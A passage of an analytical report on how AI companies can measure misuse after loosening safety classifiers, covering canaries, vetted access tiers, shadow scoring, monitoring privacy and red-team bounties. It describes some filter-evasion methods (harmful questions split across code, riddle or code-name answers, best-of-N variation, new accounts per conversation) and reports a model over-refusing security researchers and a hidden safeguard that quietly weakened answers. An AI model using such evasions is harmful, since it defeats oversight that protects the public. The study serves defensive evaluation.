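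An attacker who has never heard of the trial has even less reason to respond to it. The first stages of a secret canary therefore mostly measure what existing users do with a looser filter, including careless attackers who were already trying despite the strict one. These stages provide little information about the people the strict filter deterred, who are the main concern. Some attackers may also hear of the trial and wait for the full release.

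### A random sample or a vetted group

A company can draw its first group at random or admit only people whose identity and purpose it has checked. A random sample resembles the population that will eventually get the looser filter, so the company can use its results to predict those of a general release, subject to the problems above. But the company knows little about most of the people in a random sample, and a 1% canary in the example covers 10 million of their conversations a week.

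A vetted group keeps most of those strangers out. Its members also have more to lose, because the company knows who they are and could report them. But the vetting also makes the group a poor guide to everyone else. If 10,000 approved users produce no misuse in a year, the rule of three puts the misuse rate among them below 3 in 10,000. If the 1,000 deterred people would never have passed the check, this result, like the quiet log, is no evidence of whether they exist.

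A vetted group can, however, show whether the filter still hinders honest specialists. Security researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for specialist security work, complained that it kept refusing their requests, and OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse less. Vetted users can also show the company what legitimate but alarming work looks like, so it doesn't later mistake such work for an attack.

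The choice between a random canary and a vetted group should depend mainly on how much harm one case can do. For routine debugging, where a missed request does limited damage, a random canary is reasonable and much more informative. For research on dangerous viruses, a vetted group is better, because one answer might do irreversible harm and a canary couldn't measure a doubling of misuse anyway. A company could combine the two by drawing a random sample from customers who have passed a light identity check. It would learn more about ordinary customers than it would from a group of specialists, and would have a name for each account.

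### The access programmes of 2026

The companies have relied heavily on vetted groups when releasing their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the expansion merged two schemes that had run for six months. Project Glasswing opened the Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, and the other scheme gave vetted security teams looser filters on weaker models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, describes three tiers.

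OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it expanded in August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) set out a narrower start for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

| Programme or tier | Entry checks | What the looser setting allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, multi-factor login | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
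| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only; evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices; up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only; in-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetting; first participants enrolled in partnership with the US government | Professional biology research with Mythos 5.1 |
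| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Identity verification, account security, legal attestations | Defensive work with GPT-5.6 Sol, without its outer filters |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | The same kinds of checks, for teams doing advanced work | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model trained to refuse less |
| OpenAI: first Astra testers | A small group of "alpha testers" | Advanced cybersecurity work |

Anthropic tested its access tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security reports the results for Claude Opus 5.5, with five attempts at each of 10 challenges. Outside the programme, the filter blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, it blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest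 AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) puts the success rate with no safeguards at 67.6%. For the operations in this test, the filter offers no measurable protection once someone has Red Team Access, so safety depends on vetting and monitoring.

The result for ordinary users is reassuring, but the sample is small. Blocking all 50 attempts would put the miss rate below about 6% if the attempts were independent. But if the five attempts at a challenge tend to turn out alike, there are effectively only 10 observations, and the bound rises to 26%.

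OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anyone running a canary should first check whether another safeguard is still blocking the requests, because if it is, a lack of detected abuse is weak evidence about the filter.

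Access can also spread beyond the people it was meant for. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. Larger customers can restrict it to particular roles or workspaces. An attacker could steal an approved account, which is presumably why Anthropic requires stronger logins and OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September.

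All these programmes involve monitoring. For cyber access, Anthropic requires data retention and human review of automated flags by default, with exemptions for some organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default 30-day retention period for Mythos models, which also applies to their use in biology. OpenAI lists monitoring among Daybreak's access controls, and in August it was still working on improvements. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised activity.

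None of the companies describes a measured condition for letting more people in. OpenAI said that Astra's advanced cyber capabilities would go first to the testers and then to Daybreak Blue, without saying what result would justify the second step. Anthropic plans to open the biology programme to the broader life sciences community and is coordinating with the US government on wider access to Mythos. OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls before admitting an institution to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, but those conditions apply to individual applicants rather than to expanding access overall.

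Anthropic has widened its programme in stages. In October, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), members could apply to do security work for customers with the model, as long as the customers received only finished results, but they could not apply to build products on it. Anthropic later accepted some products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but still excluded products that let customers prompt it. This order is sensible because each step gives outsiders a little more control. But a company could follow it and still widen access too early if it hasn't decided what misuse rate would make it stop.

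CNA reports that in Glasswing's first months, between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. That figure measures the benefit of giving them access. To justify widening access, a company also needs to know how many members misused it, and to estimate what share of such cases it would have noticed.

Anthropic has one automatic limit. If an organisation exceeds its number of seats in the upper two tiers, all its workspaces lose access until the organisation is back within the limit. Headcount is easy to measure, but the same mechanism could also respond to confirmed misuse. At present, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees policy violations.

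### Whether to tell users

A random canary raises the question of whether to tell users about it. Anthropic faced a similar question in June 2026 over Fable 5's safeguards against frontier model development, which could make the model less effective without the user's knowledge.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's argument that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they must be robust. Anthropic said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly, with very few false positives. On reversing the policy, it said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also edited the model's system card to say that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from the others. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this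 category of refusals altogether.

The argument about probing also applies to a canary. If blocks are visible, an attacker can find out which group an account is in by sending one request that the old filter always blocks and seeing whether it gets through. To keep the groups secret, the company would have to hide the blocks, and honest users would again get worse answers without knowing why.

Not announcing a looser filter is easier to defend than the hidden safeguards in June, which made answers worse for the people they affected. Users in a canary get fewer mistaken blocks. Secrecy mainly affects what the company can learn. An unannounced canary attracts fewer attackers, but the company can't use it to learn how attackers would respond to news of a general release.

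A company could therefore run the trial twice. The first run would be unannounced, to find faults and measure what existing users do. For the second, the company would announce that some accounts have a looser filter, without saying which, and keep the blocks visible in both groups. A rise in misuse after the announcement would be evidence of an incentive shift, especially if it were concentrated in the canary. The second run would attract some of the attackers the company fears, so it would suit only requests where a few successful attacks would do limited damage.

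## Keeping the old filter running without letting it block

When a company eases its filter, it also changes its main way of counting misuse, so a drop in flags could mean less misuse or just a less sensitive filter. Shadow scoring avoids this ambiguity by keeping the old classifier running on the same traffic, at the same threshold, without letting it block anything.

### From silent scores to an estimate of harm

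The procedure has five steps:

1. The new filter decides whether the user gets an answer.
2. The old classifier scores the same exchange, either at that moment or later from stored logs. The company records the score, and the user notices nothing.
3. The company collects the conversations that the old filter would have blocked and the new one let through.
4. Reviewers read a sample of them and decide which were harmful.
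5. From the sample, the company estimates how many of all these conversations were harmful.

Anthropic has already done the reverse, running a new filter silently. Cunningham and colleagues had it score real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, which produced the 0.05% flag rate. The 0.38% they quote for its predecessor came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. When they rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the improvement look much smaller. Scoring the same traffic with both filters avoids this confusion.

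Running a second classifier takes extra compute, but probably not much. The new filter needs 3.5% as much compute as a rebuilt version of the older design. The original version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the two versions use similar amounts of compute, the new filter adds less than 1%.

Reviewers are scarce, so they read only a sample of the conversations that the old filter would have blocked. Suppose the new, looser filter handles 10 million conversations in a week and lets through 20,000 that the old one would have blocked. Of those 20,000, reviewers would read all the conversations that the old filter scored high, 10% of those with middling scores, and 2% of those just above its threshold.

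| Old classifier's score | Conversations | Reviewed | Found harmful | Each one stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Middling | 4,000 | 400 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Just above the threshold | 15,000 | 300 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,700 | 9 | | 76 |

If conversation *i* had a chance πᵢ of review, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when reviewers find it harmful and 0 otherwise, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of harmful conversations is the sum of *y*ᵢ/πᵢ over the reviewed conversations. Without the weights 1/πᵢ, the company might report only the 9 cases reviewers found, which is far too low. Or it might scale 9 in 1,700 up to all 20,000 conversations and get 106, which is too high because reviewers read the worst-looking conversations most often.

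Two-thirds of the estimate comes from a single conversation, and the standard error is about 51. To estimate the total more precisely, reviewers should spend most of their time on low-scoring conversations. With the same 1,700 reviews, reading about 1,200 low-scoring conversations, 400 middling ones and 100 high-scoring ones would lower the standard error to about 28. But this would leave unread 900 high-scoring conversations, where attackers are easiest to find, so a company that wants to measure harm and catch attackers has to pay for reviews for each purpose.

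The company can also use this estimate to work out *k*, the factor by which attacks multiply after the change. The old filter blocked the same kinds of request before the change, so reviewers can sample those blocked requests in the same way. If they estimated 38 harmful attempts a week before the change and 76 after it, *k* would be 2 for this kind of request. But with a standard error of 51, the estimate of 76 is also compatible with no rise.

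It is better to compare accounts than requests here. Someone might try five phrasings under the old filter and give up, but succeed on the first attempt under the new one. Harmful requests would then fall from five to one, even though successful ones rose from none to one. Reviewers should also record whether the model gave real help, since it may have refused on its own.

None of this covers harm that both filters would let through. To estimate that, reviewers would have to sample the other 9.98 million or so conversations. If they read 3,000 at random and found no harmful ones, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 10,000 harmful conversations.

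### Nine true flags among 10,000

Suppose 10 of the week's 10 million conversations involve real misuse. A classifier with 90% recall flags 9 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09%.

If a share *b* of conversations is misuse, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is one in a million, false positives far outnumber true ones unless *f* is also around one in a million. The best published filters have much higher false-positive rates than that. At the 0.05% flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues, 10 million conversations would yield 5,000 flags. Even if all 10 misuses were among them, precision would be 0.2%.

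At five minutes each, 10,009 flags would take people 834 hours to read. A company can first send them to a second, more expensive classifier. Suppose this classifier keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second review, wrongly keeps 1% | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Second review, wrongly keeps 10% | 8.1 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

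The last row is there because a second classifier's ordinary error rate may not apply to conversations the first has already misclassified. If both were trained on similar examples, the second will misclassify many of those conversations too. So it helps if the second classifier works differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal numbers, with separate text classifiers. Pairing the probe with a text classifier produced less overlap in errors than pairing two text classifiers, and stopped more attacks.

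Grouping flags by account can help even more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with 10 conversations each, and the misuse comes from two attackers with five harmful conversations each. Suppose also that the company reviews only accounts with at least three flagged conversations. If false flags fell at random, an innocent account would have about a one in 8 million chance of reaching three, so the company would review the two attackers and almost nobody else.

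But false flags aren't random. A toxicologist's ordinary work may set off the filter every week. If 500 of the accounts belong to specialists and the filter flags 20% of their conversations, about 161 of them will reach three flags. The list then has 163 accounts, two of them attackers, for a precision of 1.2%. This is still 13 times better than reading flags one by one, and a reviewer can clear many of the specialists once and remember the result.

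But this rule leaves anyone with only one or two flagged conversations off the list. An attacker who knows the rule can open a new account for every conversation, so the company also has to group accounts that share a payment method, a device or an unusual prompt.

### Patterns that no single conversation shows

Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 200 variations succeeded. That variation may look harmless by itself but is obvious alongside the other 199. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an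 operation, taken from Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to find patterns across many conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and the system sorts the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Hierarchical summarisation is a related technique in which a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can judge a long series of actions from a short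 text.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated network and banned them. Another group used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it found several attempts that a search for matching text would have missed.

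| | Cunningham and colleagues: scoring each exchange | Tamkin and colleagues: grouping conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Published cost | 3.5% of the compute of the older design | $48.81 per 100,000 conversations |
| Published accuracy | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attack attempts; 0.05% of real traffic flagged | 94% of 19,476 invented conversations sorted into the right category, against 5% for guessing |
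| When it can act | While the model is answering | Afterwards |
| Main weakness | Harm spread over many harmless-looking exchanges | A single harmful conversation |

The two accuracy figures measure different things. Sorting 94% of conversations into the right topic doesn't mean finding 94% of attackers, and Tamkin and colleagues give no recall figure for real abuse. They also say that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding rare patterns, such as a single extreme case of misuse. That is a serious gap in biology, where one case may be the whole problem. Grouping is better suited to detecting fraud, distillation and cyber campaigns, which take many conversations.

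At Clio's 2024 price, processing 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900. This is affordable for a canary, but a service with a billion conversations a week would pay about $490,000 weekly. A company could save most of that by grouping only the conversations that the old classifier flagged, but it would miss patterns made up entirely of unflagged conversations, such as the keyword requests.

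### What the old classifier misses

Shadow scoring uses the old filter as a measuring instrument, so the filter's weaknesses become measurement errors. Tamkin and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. They had a language model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but differed widely for some groups. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of conversations about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. These were older, general-purpose classifiers, but a weapons filter can have similar blind spots.

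Attackers can also find methods that a classifier's developers did not anticipate. Cunningham and colleagues describe two that worked against the older design. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful question across a piece of code and asks the model to put it together. In the other, the model answers in riddles or with substitute names for chemicals, and the classifier that reads only the answer finds nothing wrong. If a company kept that older design as its shadow filter, the count would leave out many such attacks, even if they became much more common. The filter that Fable 5 launched with also missed the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, and a copy running silently would keep missing it.

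Attackers can't probe the old classifier while it runs silently, because it never reacts to their requests. Once the new filter permits a type of request, attackers also no longer need to disguise it, so the old classifier may recognise it more easily than when it was blocking. Shadow scores should therefore be most reliable for requests the company has just started to allow, and least reliable for attempts to get what it still forbids.

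This advantage fades as the classifier ages. People start to discuss new software and new chemicals, while newer models write differently and work through longer tasks than those in the classifier's training data. A falling count may then mean only that the classifier is missing more abuse. The company can check by regularly running it on a fixed set of known harmful examples and a second set of recently discovered attacks. If it still catches the known examples but increasingly misses the recent attacks, it is out of date. Retraining it would break the comparison with earlier weeks, so the company should run the old and retrained versions side by side for a while.

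When a company eases its filters more than once, it also has to decide which old filter to keep running. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The drop was about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.1 had already cut cyber interventions by around 60%. If the two cyber figures measured the same thing, Fable 5.2 would block only about 16% as much in cybersecurity as Fable 5 did before September.

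A company that shadows only the previous filter would measure the effect of each of these steps but not their combined effect. Three small increases in misuse, each within the margin of error, could add up to a large one. Keeping the launch filter as a permanent reference would avoid this, as long as its developers can keep it working with newer models.

### Traffic that the company does not keep

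The old classifier can still score live traffic from business customers with zero data retention, and the company could keep the scores without the text. But without the text, the company can't check whether a flag was right, rescore conversations with a better classifier, or link one conversation to another. If a fifth of the traffic in the earlier example had zero retention, the company might scale its 76 harmful conversations up to 95, but that assumes misuse is equally common in the traffic it can't read.

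In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its strongest models and began storing prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this overrode existing agreements. Nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which the company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success".

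Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's compromise, works as follows:

1. The customer stores prompts and answers for 30 days in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, scans the stored data from time to time in sessions of 15 minutes. It looks across many requests for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen logins.
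3. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the conversations, but not their text.
4. The customer's security staff read the conversations, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't open the conversations.

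Anthropic introduced the system in phases. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried it privately before the public beta in November. The beta covered Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft's to follow.

The old classifier could in principle run in the same place and report only its counts. The estimate of harm would then depend on the customers' own reviews. A bank has strong reason to report a stolen login but less reason to report an employee, while a front company set up by attackers would call every alert a false positive. Anthropic would still have the number and type of alerts, so it could become suspicious of a customer that dismissed dozens of them. An attack spread over stolen accounts at several companies might be harder to spot, because each company's conversations are stored separately. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic doesn't use this data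 to train classifiers, so the filter won't learn from attacks that appear only in this data.

In November, Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the models that eligible customers could use in the meantime with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the arrangement to customers' internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may offer it to their own business customers. The real-time classifiers stay on, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement for reasons including misuse.

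This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own case for retaining data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. The interim arrangement leaves Anthropic with little more than those separate checks. Anthropic also reports thefts of business customers' credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring.

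### The privacy objection

The base rates make the objection stronger. If people read every flagged conversation in the earlier example, about 10,000 of the 10,009 would be innocent. Some would contain medical questions, legal advice or trade secrets, and the work most likely to set off a filter, such as security testing, is often among the most confidential. Stored conversations can also leak, or a court can demand them. Many of the banks and law firms that Anthropic consulted have rules about who may see certain information, so a promise that reviewers will behave well doesn't solve their problem.

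Anthropic replies that it keeps the data briefly and that people rarely look at it. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a conversation is under investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. It also says it doesn't train its models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

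A second automated review strengthens this reply because it could reduce the number of conversations people read from 10,009 to about 108. Summaries can reduce that number further, but they carry privacy risks. Clio normally removes personal details from summaries, discards small groups and has a model check what remains. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries. For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps small groups and skips the final check to trace abuse to individual accounts. Privacy then depends mainly on restricting which staff can see the results.

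For businesses, customer-held storage is better than promises about staff, though the AI company can then no longer review flagged conversations itself. OpenAI may go further. Metz reports that it offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models and is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. An old classifier running inside the protected system could still produce counts, but OpenAI couldn't check whether a flag was right.

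## Red-team bounties before and after the change

Canaries and shadow scoring only work if someone attacks the filter. A company can make sure of this by paying testers to attack it. A tester who earns an hourly wage will try even if she expects to fail, so her failure is evidence that the filter is hard to beat.

Paid attacks measure only how hard the filter is to beat. If testers beat the looser filter in half the time, the company still has to estimate how many more people will attack it. A bounty can therefore help predict *k*, the factor by which attacks multiply after the change, but it can't measure it directly.

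### Testing both filters in the same way

To compare two filters fairly, the company has to keep everything else the same:

1. It chooses tasks that both the old and the new rules forbid. Searching source code for flaws, for example, no longer takes a jailbreak once the new rules allow it.
2. It assigns testers to the two filters at random. Both groups get the same main model, tools, pay, rewards and time.
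3. It tests both filters in the same weeks, for the same reason that a canary needs a control group running alongside it.
4. Graders judge the answers without knowing which filter let them through.
5. After the release, the company repeats the test on both filters with new testers. If the old filter has also become easier to beat, attack methods have improved in general.

Hiring one team to test the strict filter in March and the looser one in April would be cheaper, but the team would have had practice by the second test. Suppose the strict filter takes a new team 20 hours to beat, the looser one takes 10, and practice cuts the time for a second test by 30%. The team then needs 20 hours in March and 7 in April, and the company concludes that easing the filter cuts the effort by 65%, when the true figure is 50%.

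Alternating the order can correct for this. Half the testers start with the strict filter and half with the looser one.

| Testers who start with | Hours, strict filter | Hours, looser filter | Looser divided by strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strict filter | 20 | 7 | 0.35 |
| The looser filter | 14 | 10 | 0.71 |

Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 0.5, the right answer. But this works only if practice helps equally in either order, and it probably doesn't. A jailbreak that beats the strict filter will usually beat the looser one too, so testers who start with the strict filter may finish the second test in minutes. Those who start with the looser filter may have to start over on the strict one. Using different testers for each filter avoids the problem, but the company then needs more of them because skill varies so much. If it can't find enough, it can alternate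 the order and give most weight to each tester's first test.

### Measuring effort instead of wins and losses

A bounty that pays only for a universal jailbreak produces very little data if nobody finds one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also uses data from partial successes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. This one concerns a hypothetical company and covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

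Experts first write harmful requests that represent the steps of a real project, such as developing a weapon. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the filter to them. If the requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the experts write safer substitutes, and the company trains its safeguards to refuse these just as thoroughly.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered. It includes contractors, who earn a flat wage plus a bonus, and bounty participants, who are paid only for success. None of them should own shares in the company. Testers can rephrase a request, split it up or take the easiest ones first. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.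 It combines these evasion curves into one and extends it beyond the hours tested.

Clymer and colleagues estimate the delay from account bans separately. If the company kept banning its testers, they would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. So the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The team can't use illegal methods, so experts estimate how long those would take.

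This matters when a company eases a filter, because fewer flags can also mean fewer bans. A tester might need 10 hours to get 20 requests past the strict filter and trigger four bans. If replacing each banned account takes three hours, her total is 22 hours. With the looser filter, she might need six hours and trigger one ban, for a total of nine. Her total time falls by 59%, although the time she spends jailbreaking falls by only 40%. The company could avoid some of this loss by letting the old classifier's silent scores count towards bans.

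The hypothetical company also patches its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. During the test it patches after every three fulfilled requests as well, so that a tester with a universal jailbreak can't work through the whole list before the next patch. In a paired test, the company has to patch both filters on the same schedule so that differences in patching don't affect the comparison.

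### From effort to harm

The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues turns an evasion curve into an estimate of the extra harm caused by releasing the model. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of misuse attempts a year |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt |
| *T*, with density *f*(*t*) | Time a novice is willing to spend before giving up |
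| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the AI model |
| *p*₁(*t*) | The same chance with the model and no safeguards |
| *p*₂(*t*) | The same chance with the model and its safeguards |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards |

The red team supplies *E*(*r*), and experts estimate most of the rest, partly from tests of what the model can do. The safeguards delay a novice without changing what the answers are worth to them:

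*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same point, and the same chance of success, *E*(*r*) days later. The yearly harm with the safeguarded model (*R*₂), the harm without any AI model (*R*₀) and the uplift (*U*) are then:

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*₀ = *aD* ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

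The paper prints the formula for *R*₀ with *p*₁ in place of *p*₀. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines *R*₀ as the risk when nobody has the model. Safeguards can only delay success, so the printed formula would also make the uplift zero or negative for every model, and every model would pass the test.

In this invented example, a project needs 60 requests, at two a day, and has a 10% chance of success once somebody finishes it. Ten people start each year, and the share still working after *t* days is *e* to the power −*t*/60. (Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, but this example has no such cutoff.) Without AI, the project takes 180 days. Getting each request past the strict filter takes two days, and getting it past the looser filter takes one. *D* is one incident.

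| | Days to finish | Share who last that long | Incidents a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 180 | 5.0% | 0.050 | – |
| Strict filter | 30 + 120 = 150 | 8.2% | 0.082 | 0.032 |
| Looser filter | 30 + 60 = 90 | 22.3% | 0.223 | 0.173 |
| No safeguards | 30 | 60.7% | 0.607 | 0.557 |

Halving the evasion time makes the uplift more than five times larger. The model adds one incident every 31 years with the strict filter and one every six years with the looser one. Most people gave up before finishing under the strict filter, but many of them finish under the looser one. With the printed formula, the uplift under the strict filter would be 0.082 − 0.607, or −0.525, as if releasing the model prevented an incident every two years.

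Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts. Their model therefore accounts for people who give up sooner or later depending on the filter, but not for people who never start because of it. If the looser filter also doubled the number who start, from 10 to 20, there would be 0.446 incidents a year. The uplift would be about 0.40, or 12 times its level under the strict filter. A red team cannot measure how many people would start under the looser filter.

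The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and says the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause great harm. The model is more useful for comparing two filters than for predicting the number of incidents, because some errors affect both filters alike.

### What paid testers have found

Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard system. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One aim of the company's standing programme, according to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is to test whether its monitoring detects such attacks. This is valuable because the company can find out exactly when a paid attack began, then check whether and when its monitors raised an alarm.

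Anthropic used both bounties and contracted testers for Fable 5. The table shows the cybersecurity tests it reported at the June launch, then those it reported in September for Fable 5.1, which has the eased filter.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June: public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| June: private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
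| June: Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one method, about five more on another | A working Firefox exploit; some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| June: 10a Labs | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| September: Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| September: 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
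| September: Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 pieces of flawed code, 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two dual-use questions |

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Those hours are an estimate and came from the public bounty, in which people attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. Only the private bounty used Fable 5 itself. Spread over 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours comes to 36 seconds each, so many attempts were probably brief.

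The September tests were nearly a paired design, because Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used the same tasks as in June. The results suggest that the eased filter was no weaker against what it was still meant to block. But the main model had also changed, the testers had practised, and Trajectory Labs may not have spent the same time on each task. The results also depend on the rules for counting successes. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work and that the other 10 consisted of separate requests that its policy allowed. Graders using stricter rules might have counted some of those as breaks, so a paired test needs the same rules in both rounds.

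The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also red-teamed Fable 5. Its testers sometimes got several steps of a malicious task from the model but could not reliably complete long tasks. Testing was still under way at launch, and the institute warned against using the hours it had spent to compare Fable 5 with other models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

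UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, attributes the difference to targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers, and says it had little to do with how capable the models were. On one model, the testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and far less for other kinds of harm. So a company that eases a classifier may remove much of its model's resistance to attack, and it can't use the results of a biology bounty to predict how well a cyber filter will work.

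*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of breaking four leading models, tested under identical conditions. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the models. Testing the old and new versions of a filter this way would be a good measure of how much protection a company had given up.

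### Two rounds without a break

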